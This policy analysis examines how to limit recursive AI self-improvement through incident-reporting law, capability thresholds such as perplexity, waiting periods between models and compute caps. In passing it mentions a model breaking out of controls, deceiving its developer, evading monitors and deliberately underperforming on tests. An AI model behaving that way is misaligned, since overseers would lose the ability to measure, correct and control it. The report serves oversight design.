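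New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar to California's SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. Illinois also has a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. The report concludes that California still needs to respond to the challenges of recursive self-improvement.

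IFP identifies a large gap in the California and New York laws, which do not require disclosure specifically about automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July breakout. Under California's SB 53, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is also reportable, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic says its SB 53 framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. Automated research is not a separate item on that list.

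The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The model's developer must test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties generally begin when the developer puts the model on the EU market, and the Act exempts research and development before then. Its recitals also exclude models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others. That exclusion might not cover an AI company's research agents, because the company's products depend on their work.

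The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider, and expects evaluators to test models with realistic scaffolding and tools. But the code is voluntary, and a company that only revises the harness around someone else's model does not take on the developer's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on those duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computing power.

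The EU's incident reporting requirements are also uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the relevant definition suits finished AI systems better than the models inside them. LawAI argues for reading the definition in light of the law's purpose, as EU courts normally do, but a company planning its research this year cannot know whether a court would agree.

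### The August 2026 blueprint

IFP's blueprint makes 23 recommendations to the US government. It responds to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. IFP interprets pacing as a conditional plan in which experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research, defences or new uses of existing models.

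IFP wants companies to publish more about how they automate research. Useful figures would include how much computing power is used for experiments designed by AI and how much for those designed by people, how often people review each type of task, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. IFP opposes a legal duty to publish these figures. Under its proposal, the law would only require companies to disclose how they manage the risks and what behaviour they train their models to follow, and to report incidents to the government.

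This is a weak point in the plan. IFP considers the commercial concerns manageable, but Anthropic removed similar information from METR's assessment because it could help competitors. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), another blueprint from August, would instead require companies to send the federal government confidential quarterly reports on automated research and give notice of any material change within four business days. Companies have less reason to resist confidential reports, but independent researchers could not check them.

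The blueprint would also give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside AI companies. The center would write guidelines on human oversight of automated research and on monitoring agents.

Two bills in Congress address the internal use of AI models. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use and notice of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that can materially accelerate AI research "when unprompted". Read literally, that phrase could exclude a model that does the same research because an employee told it to.

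### Anthropic's legislative framework

The Advanced AI Framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Automated research is one of the four catastrophic risks these developers would have to assess.

Developers would publish a risk report every six months, covering their public models and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. An independent evaluator would see the full report, test the strongest models and publish a review. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. An agency could seek fines or block further deployments if a developer skipped these steps or its models posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Under one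 option, the agency would have to go to court first.

The framework's remedies restrict the deployment and use of models, but it does not propose a power to halt a research project, which leaves a gap in how it covers automated research. Its definition of a critical incident also closely follows California's, so an event like the July breakout might still go unreported.

A draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress was narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated research would not be a ground for blocking a model. Developers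 could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic said its leaked draft bill represented the proposals in its framework, but that the leak put the company on the defensive. In November Amodei set out broader principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improvement. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that these principles met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

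### Objections to regulating research

Small developers and academics may not be able to afford evaluators, lawyers and regular reports. SB 53 and Anthropic's framework largely spare them these expenses through thresholds, and a student running AutoResearch on one chip would have no duties under either. The thresholds have this effect because both measures regulate large developers rather than harnesses. A law that regulated harness code directly would apply to the student too.

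A general limit on publishing harness research would leave knowledge of how agents revise their harnesses, and how they cheat while doing so, with the companies that already have the most computing power. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from public papers. IFP notes that OpenAI published the design and training method of GPT-3 in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. Companies have since become more secretive. Delaying a few especially dangerous results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their cryptographic findings, would do less damage.

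Rules can also fall behind the technology. An analysis in Lawfare warns that many state and federal proposals treat AI as static and that their definitions may not fit later models. *Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in ineffective rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

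Anthropic proposes that an agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers. It also suggests that a capability threshold may eventually be a better test than the computing power used in training. A yearly review looks slow given that Anthropic changed its own policy five times in less than five months. An agency could update technical guidance more often than a legislature can amend a law, but it would need staff who understand automated research and can see how companies are using it.

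## What should a limit on self-improvement measure?

Most laws on frontier models use training compute to decide which models they cover, but Anthropic has suggested that a capability threshold may eventually work better. That threshold would need a number that rises as self-improvement becomes dangerous.

### What makes a measure usable

The number used to set a limit has to track the risk that models will improve faster than people can understand and supervise them. It has to be available before a company trains its next model. The company shouldn't be able to change the number without changing its research. Outsiders also have to be able to check it, because a company that wants to continue is a poor judge of whether it has reached its limit.

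None of the five main candidates passes all four tests.

| Measure | Tracks the risk | Available in time | Resists gaming | Outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Less each year, as methods improve | Yes, before training starts | Fairly well | Partly, from chips and electricity use |
| Scores on research tasks | Until models get nearly everything right | Once the model exists | Poorly, if developers train on similar tasks | If they can run the model |
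| Rate of progress | Closely | Late, because it takes several models | Depends on the baseline | Only with internal scores |
| Share of research done without people | Closely | Yes | Poorly, if the definition is loose | Only with internal records |
| Perplexity, or how well a model predicts text | Partly, because it misses later training | Early in a model's development | Disputed | Only with the raw model |

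### Training compute

A developer can calculate before a training run how many operations it will use. No other candidate gives such early notice.

A limit on training compute would loosen over time, because the same amount of compute produces a better model every year. If training became 2.5 times as efficient each year, a run of 10^26 operations two years from now would match one of about 6 × 10^26 today. AI that speeds up research also speeds up the search for efficient methods, so the limit would loosen fastest when self-improvement was accelerating. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to compute as a measure for this reason.

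### Scores on research tasks

Tests of research skill come closer to measuring the ability that matters. Companies mostly use them to set an upper bound on a model's ability, arguing that a model that fails the test can't be dangerous in that way. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* warns that this argument is failing because models now pass too many of the tests. A model that passes them all could be slightly or far above the level they were meant to detect. One suggested replacement is unsolved problems, but by the time a model solves one, it already has the ability.

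In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Most of its autonomy tests were saturated, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the evidence was inadequate. The survey itself had weaknesses, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

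METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. Its own tests had shown that the model lacked important research abilities, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

### The developers' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for self-improvement. The entries below for OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* are from the 2025 versions. Companies revise these documents often.

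| Developer | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Progress is twice as fast as before AI began to accelerate it | An early warning of "dramatic acceleration", which under the 2025 policy required security able to stop states from stealing the weights |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
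| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | An AI agent surpasses human research scientists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind "acceleration", September 2025 | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a review of the safety case |
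| Google DeepMind "automation", September 2025 | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Stronger security still, and the same review |

Only OpenAI's "Critical" threshold calls for a halt, and one of its two triggers would come late. OpenAI's example of that trigger was a new generation of models in four weeks. If that pace had to last three months to count, the company would have produced about three more generations by then. The other trigger, an agent better than human scientists, is meant to give earlier warning.

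### Anthropic's factor-of-two threshold

There is already a dispute about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, which the news site SiliconANGLE quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that it had not reached this level but was less confident of this than before. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company decided not to release a more powerful internal model but was not slowing development broadly.

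In November METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold itself seemed to have been crossed.

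The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the company's or the evaluator's estimates. A better rule would specify what to do when the answer is unclear. For example, it could require a company to treat a threshold as crossed unless the company can show that it probably hasn't been. Anthropic had found a factor above two plausible, so under this rule it might have had to act in August.

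The result also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best scores on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that developers started to build reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Progress had therefore almost reached a threshold of double the earlier pace before AI did much of the research, but it would have to double again to reach a threshold based on the faster period that followed. Anyone setting a rate threshold has to specify the baseline years and whether to count all acceleration or only the part that AI caused. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold pace falls to about 1.7-fold if only AI's share counts.

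Measuring a rate also takes time. Anthropic's August report covered events up to 15 July, and METR published its review 16 weeks after that date, on 5 November. In that time, a company moving at twice its old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in 32 weeks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers even the first month of delay long by current standards.

Evaluators could shorten the delay by tracking internal models instead of public releases. METR found it useful to know when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, because a model can start to help with research long before its public release. But outsiders can't check such dates, and METR acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

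### The share of research done without people

A company could instead measure how much of its research AI does by itself. This could give an earlier warning than measuring the rate of progress, because AI may take over the work before that work produces better models.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures for companies to publish: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how each company divides its computing power. For the first, it estimates that Claude led 26% of the work in August. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

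The share of research done by AI can vary widely with the unit of measurement. Suppose agents design 90 experiments that take one hour of computing each, and people design ten that take 100 hours each. The agents' experiments make up 90% of the total but use only about 8% of the computing time. A company near its limit could report the lower figure. It could also have an employee click "approve" on every experiment without reading it, and report that people were involved in all of its research.

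The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, looks at how the research is set up. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which setups need stronger safeguards.

Two companies can have AI agents do the same share of their research and still face very different risks. Suppose agents do 60% of the research at both. At the first, people start every training run and control the tests that score the results. At the second, agents can start training runs and change the tests. A mistake at the second company could affect the next model before anyone noticed it.

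An evaluator could check much of this from the agents' permissions and activity logs, without estimating how much faster research has become. But permissions don't show how capable the agents are, so a rule based on them alone would restrict a weak agent with broad permissions as strictly as a strong one.

### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model on average gives the right next word a probability of one in six, its perplexity is six, the same uncertainty as in guessing the roll of a fair die. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of one.

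The average is a geometric mean. For *n* words, where *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first correct word, and so on:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives two correct words probabilities of 1/4 and 1/9, the product of those probabilities is 1/36. The square root of 1/36 is 1/6, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, six.

Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. With the natural logarithm, a perplexity of six is a loss of about 1.79. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the tokens (words or parts of words) in a huge amount of text.

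In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's scores. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the average probability of the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the latter model.

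Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects more of them at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. This supports using perplexity as the measure, because tests of particular skills can miss an ability that nobody thought to look for. But nobody knows which score would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in his response, writing that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

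### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

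On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with developers required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and said OpenAI's pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

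In a commentary, Downes (2026) calls Altman and Brockman's proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that moves only when safeguards improve could hold for years if they don't. But the proposal can't yet restrain companies, because Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

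Perplexity also fits the stated aim poorly. Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but a score of 0.70 doesn't show how a model compares with a person at research, persuasion or anything else. Developers would need separate tests to make that comparison.

If developers want a limit at 0.70, they may have little time to agree on it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's scores and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

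OpenAI tested the models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

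Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
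| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores more than 15 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly the same loss while their index scores rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz similarly observes that in OpenAI's data, loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit on loss alone would have missed most of the progress in that period.

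Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its loss by adjusting its training or the format of the test. The third is that a cap on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous.

The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable, according to Kaplan. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models also divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/36. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 36. The other splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/6, and has a perplexity of 6, although it predicts the word no better. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust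 for, such as by measuring loss per character, and that OpenAI had not yet made a specific proposal.

### How a target can stop measuring the risk

People choose a measure because it has tended to correlate with what they care about. According to Goodhart's law, that correlation can disappear once someone benefits from changing only the measure.

Until now, developers have tried to make perplexity as low as possible, because a model that predicts text better is usually more useful. A limit on how low it can go would give them a reason to keep it high. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and the test consists of computer code. A developer could leave some code out of pretraining, finish at 0.72 and then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to program. The model would pass the test but might be as capable as one that failed it.

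Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures, unless a company deliberately makes its model worse on a known set of texts. Outside evaluators could make that harder by testing the raw model on varied texts the developer has never seen. They would still need another measure for later training.

The other candidate measures can also be gamed. A limit on test scores rewards a model that deliberately does badly, and a limit on the share of research done by AI rewards meaningless human approvals. Even a limit on the rate of progress could lead a company to delay measuring its best internal model.

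Kaplan proposes using several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. This makes the limit harder to game, because a trick that changes one measure may not affect the others. Whoever sets the limit would have to decide in advance what happens when only some measures exceed their thresholds. If exceeding any one threshold triggers safeguards, a company can't avoid the limit by choosing the measure that suits it, but false alarms will be more common.

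Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects to any limit that applies only to finished models. A company could keep its models below the limit while its researchers continued to find better training methods. When the limit rose, or someone stole the methods, capability could jump. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power available for AI development or, failing that, require a delay before companies use new models. Measures of capability could still help decide when such restrictions begin and how strict they should be.

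## Would a waiting period between models work?

In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could later lengthen this period substantially. The proposal includes a narrow exception for safety and security work.

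In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end is mundane work that AI companies have used models for over many years, such as writing code that filters data. At the other is full RSI, which he thinks may soon be possible and would be dangerous. He offers the waiting period as a principled way to draw a line between the two.

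The rule would be easier to apply than a ban on particular activities. Companies could keep using their older models for everything they do now, so nobody would have to sort thousands of everyday uses into harmless and dangerous ones. The newest model's uses would need sorting, but only for a few months.

### Anthropic's voluntary steps

The same essay announced several steps that Anthropic is taking by itself, including moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, fixing flaws in its systems, and the three delays or pauses in the table below. Amodei calls the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

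| Measure | What it restricts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed law | Use of a significantly more capable model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Anthropic's trial | The same use, for each model that advances the frontier | 14 days after training |
| Training delay | The start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve |

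The 14-day wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Safety and security work can continue during the wait. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's training delay gives it time to strengthen its security and the model's alignment, and was not a response to a specific incident.

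A pause on public releases does little to slow self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model in its own research. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back public releases unless the company also delays development and internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) calls for testing earlier in development because internal use carries its own risks.

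In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei calling the training delay "very substantial". The delay is long, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But research continues during the delay, so the training run can start in January with better methods. Lifland estimates that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

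### How the wait slows the feedback loop

Suppose, for illustration, that a new model arrives every 120 days and each makes capabilities research 20% faster than its predecessor did. With a 14-day wait, researchers use the predecessor for 14 days and the new model for 106, so their average gain is 20% × 106/120, or about 18%. With a 90-day wait, they use the new model for only 30 days, and the average gain is 5%.

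Research continues during the wait because the older model stays in use, at about 83% of the speed the new model would allow. A 14-day wait therefore delays the next model by a little over two days, and a 90-day wait by 15. The rule postpones the feedback but does not remove it, because each new model still makes research 20% faster once the wait ends. After four models, research is about twice as fast as before.

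The same wait has a larger effect if models arrive more often. This table shows the average gain over the predecessor, assuming each model still brings a 20% gain.

| Days between models | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 18% | 10% | 5% |
| 60 | 15% | 0% | −8% |
| 30 | 11% | −17% | −31% |

A negative figure means researchers spend some or all of their time with models older than the predecessor. For example, if a new model arrives every 30 days, a 90-day wait leaves researchers three models behind.

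A fixed wait also limits how many times a year one model can help build the next. If each model has to wait 90 days before it can do so, only about four models can be built this way each year. The limit is about six with a 60-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait. This fits Amodei's description of the rule as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. But the rule does not limit how much each model improves on the last, or require people to direct the research after the wait.

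### How much time the rule could buy

Estimates of the total delay come mainly from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) used this model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. In their estimates, a 60-day wait between models delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

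Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates the effect on two earlier milestones: an AI system that can fully automate AI research and one that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

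These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. They assume that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

The delays are longer than in the illustration partly because each new model may speed up research by much more than 20%. If a model doubled the speed, research during a 60-day wait would run at half the pace it could have, and the wait would delay it by 30 days instead of ten. A rule that has little effect today could therefore have a much larger one once AI does most of the research.

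Even so, the estimates fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not add that much time. The mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical of the 14-day trial. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then add only 84 days.

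Häggström counts each wait as a complete stop, so the calculation probably overstates the delay. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days would support the criticism better. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop building such systems altogether, and objects that the company will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

Lifland supports the waiting period and considers the 14-day trial useful practice, but wants a longer wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that only models trained at least nine months earlier be allowed to help with AI research.

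### What testers could learn in 14, 60 or 90 days

A wait also gives people time to find faults in a model before it helps to build the next one. Two weeks contain only ten working days, whereas at least 20 are appropriate for most systemic risks under the EU's code of practice, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three weeks evaluating it. A two-week wait is therefore long enough for standard tests of hacking, deception and dangerous knowledge, but probably too short for an outside evaluator to investigate a surprising result.

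A 60-day wait contains about 43 working days. In that time, testers could finish a four-week evaluation, ask the developer to fix what they found and test the repaired model. Ninety days would leave room for a third round or for longer tests. METR's study of research at Anthropic, which covered the whole company rather than one model, took about 11 weeks, so it would have fit within 90 days but not 60.

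Extra computers can't replace all of this time. Testers can run 1,000 copies of a one-day task at once, but they can't finish a month-long task in two weeks unless the model works faster. Anthropic had this difficulty with Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using the model internally under monitoring.

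A waiting period could therefore end before the worst problems appear. Companies could reduce this risk by using the new model for permitted safety work during the wait and monitoring it closely, since real work may reveal faults that tests miss. They could also widen its access in stages afterwards.

A model can complete a waiting period and still be unsafe. If testers found a serious fault on day 59 of a 60-day wait, the model could still start capabilities research when the wait ended unless someone intervened. Amodei's plan deals with this separately by giving the government power to block internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

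### Which models count as more capable?

The rule applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so someone has to decide how to measure capability and where to set the threshold. A company could avoid a badly written rule by improving its model in small steps.

Suppose a waiting period applies to any model that scores at least five points higher than the one before it on a capability index. A company with a model at 150 releases an upgrade to its researchers every month, each two points better than the last. After six months the researchers have a model at 162, and none of the upgrades had to wait.

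*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal from earlier in November, uses a better comparison, between each new version and the last model that completed its wait. In its example, the third upgrade scores 156, six points above that model, and has to wait. The proposal would also penalise developers that wrongly claim a model is exempt, and set a minimum capability so that the rule doesn't apply to harmless models.

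Another solution is to make every version wait. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a lag under which a company could do AI research only with models of at least a certain age, or with models no more capable than those it had that long ago. A company would then gain nothing from small upgrades. But a harmless bug fix would have to wait as long as a major advance, unless the rule limited capability instead of age.

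A new harness might not count as a new model under any of these definitions. During the wait, a company could improve the harness around an older model that has already completed its waiting period. A better harness can sometimes make a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so the rule would need to treat a large gain from a harness like a new model.

### When does the clock start?

The waiting period in Anthropic's trial starts after training, but developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, before training ends. Without a rule for checkpoints, a company could use an almost finished model for research before the waiting period starts.

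Starting the waiting period at the first checkpoint would create a different loophole. A company could register an early, weak version, keep training for 60 days, and then immediately use a much stronger model.

Under the rule that annawang prefers, each checkpoint would have its own waiting period. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. If the weights changed, the fingerprint would no longer match. The minimum wait would start at ten days and could rise to 90.

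This closes both loopholes, but it makes repairs slower. If testers find a fault on day 40 and the developer retrains the model to fix it, the waiting period starts again for the repaired version, so a company might leave a minor fault alone. The proposal allows an auditor to approve early use of one named checkpoint in an emergency, such as to stop a model that is already causing damage, but not for ordinary repairs.

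Training could continue during the waiting period. A ban on training the next checkpoint would slow progress more, but it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and methods would still improve during the ban.

### Capability gains from permitted work

A California bill introduced in December 2026 shows how hard it is to separate permitted from prohibited work. Starting in April 2027, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would impose a waiting period after the last change to a model's weights. The length of the wait is still undecided. During the wait, a very large developer could train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research or use its output to materially improve frontier models or training methods.

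Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*, and have advised one of its sponsoring organisations. But they point out that a startup could buy access to the new model, use it to find a better training method and pass the method to the developer. A ban on using such results would be hard to enforce if the startup published them.

They are more worried about an exemption for models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer. Training methods are improving so fast that a new model below this limit may already be better than older, larger models that have completed a wait of several months. A company could then do its research with the small new model without waiting. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

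Safety work could also produce capability gains, as learning from human feedback did. Even if reviewers kept the results of exempt work out of capabilities research, researchers would learn which training methods had worked by evaluating the new model, and they could use that knowledge with the help of an older model. A waiting period can prevent this only if it also stops people from studying the new model.

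### Checking that a company waits

An auditor needs to know which model each team is using. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the purpose, user, model and chip-hours of all their computing work. An auditor could compare these logs with the date each model's wait ended. If a research team ran a model on day 20 of a 60-day wait, the company would have to show that the work was exempt.

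Dean and Larsen think basic logging would be too easy to cheat, but that further checks could limit the error in reported computing use to about 6%, even if a company tried to deceive its auditors. That may be accurate enough to judge how a company divides its chips, but it could be too imprecise for a waiting period. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading company's chips could run at least two million expert researchers, so by that estimate 6% of the chips could run at least 120,000.

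SB 27 would begin with weaker checks. It would not require independent verification of companies' reports on computing use until October 2028, 18 months after the waiting period starts, and would give the regulator no power to audit before then.

The main alternative is a cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research. In their summary of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, several times the delay Gould and Bostock estimate for a 60-day wait. A cap would have an immediate effect because it cuts the number of experiments a company can run, while a wait has most of its effect once new models greatly speed up research. In their November comparison, elifland and romeo rate caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, and favour using both.

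## Could a limit hold among rival companies and countries?

A company loses little by observing a waiting period if its rivals wait too, but it could lose its lead if they don't. Countries have the same problem with any limit on self-improvement.

### The incentive to move first

Suppose companies A and B have equally good new models. Each can wait 60 days before using its model for capabilities research, or start immediately. This table scores the outcomes from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first.

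| | B waits | B moves |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A moves | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company gets more if both wait than if both move. But if B waits, A gets 4 by moving and 3 by waiting, and if B moves, A gets 1 by moving and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by moving whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both move and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the leading AI companies.

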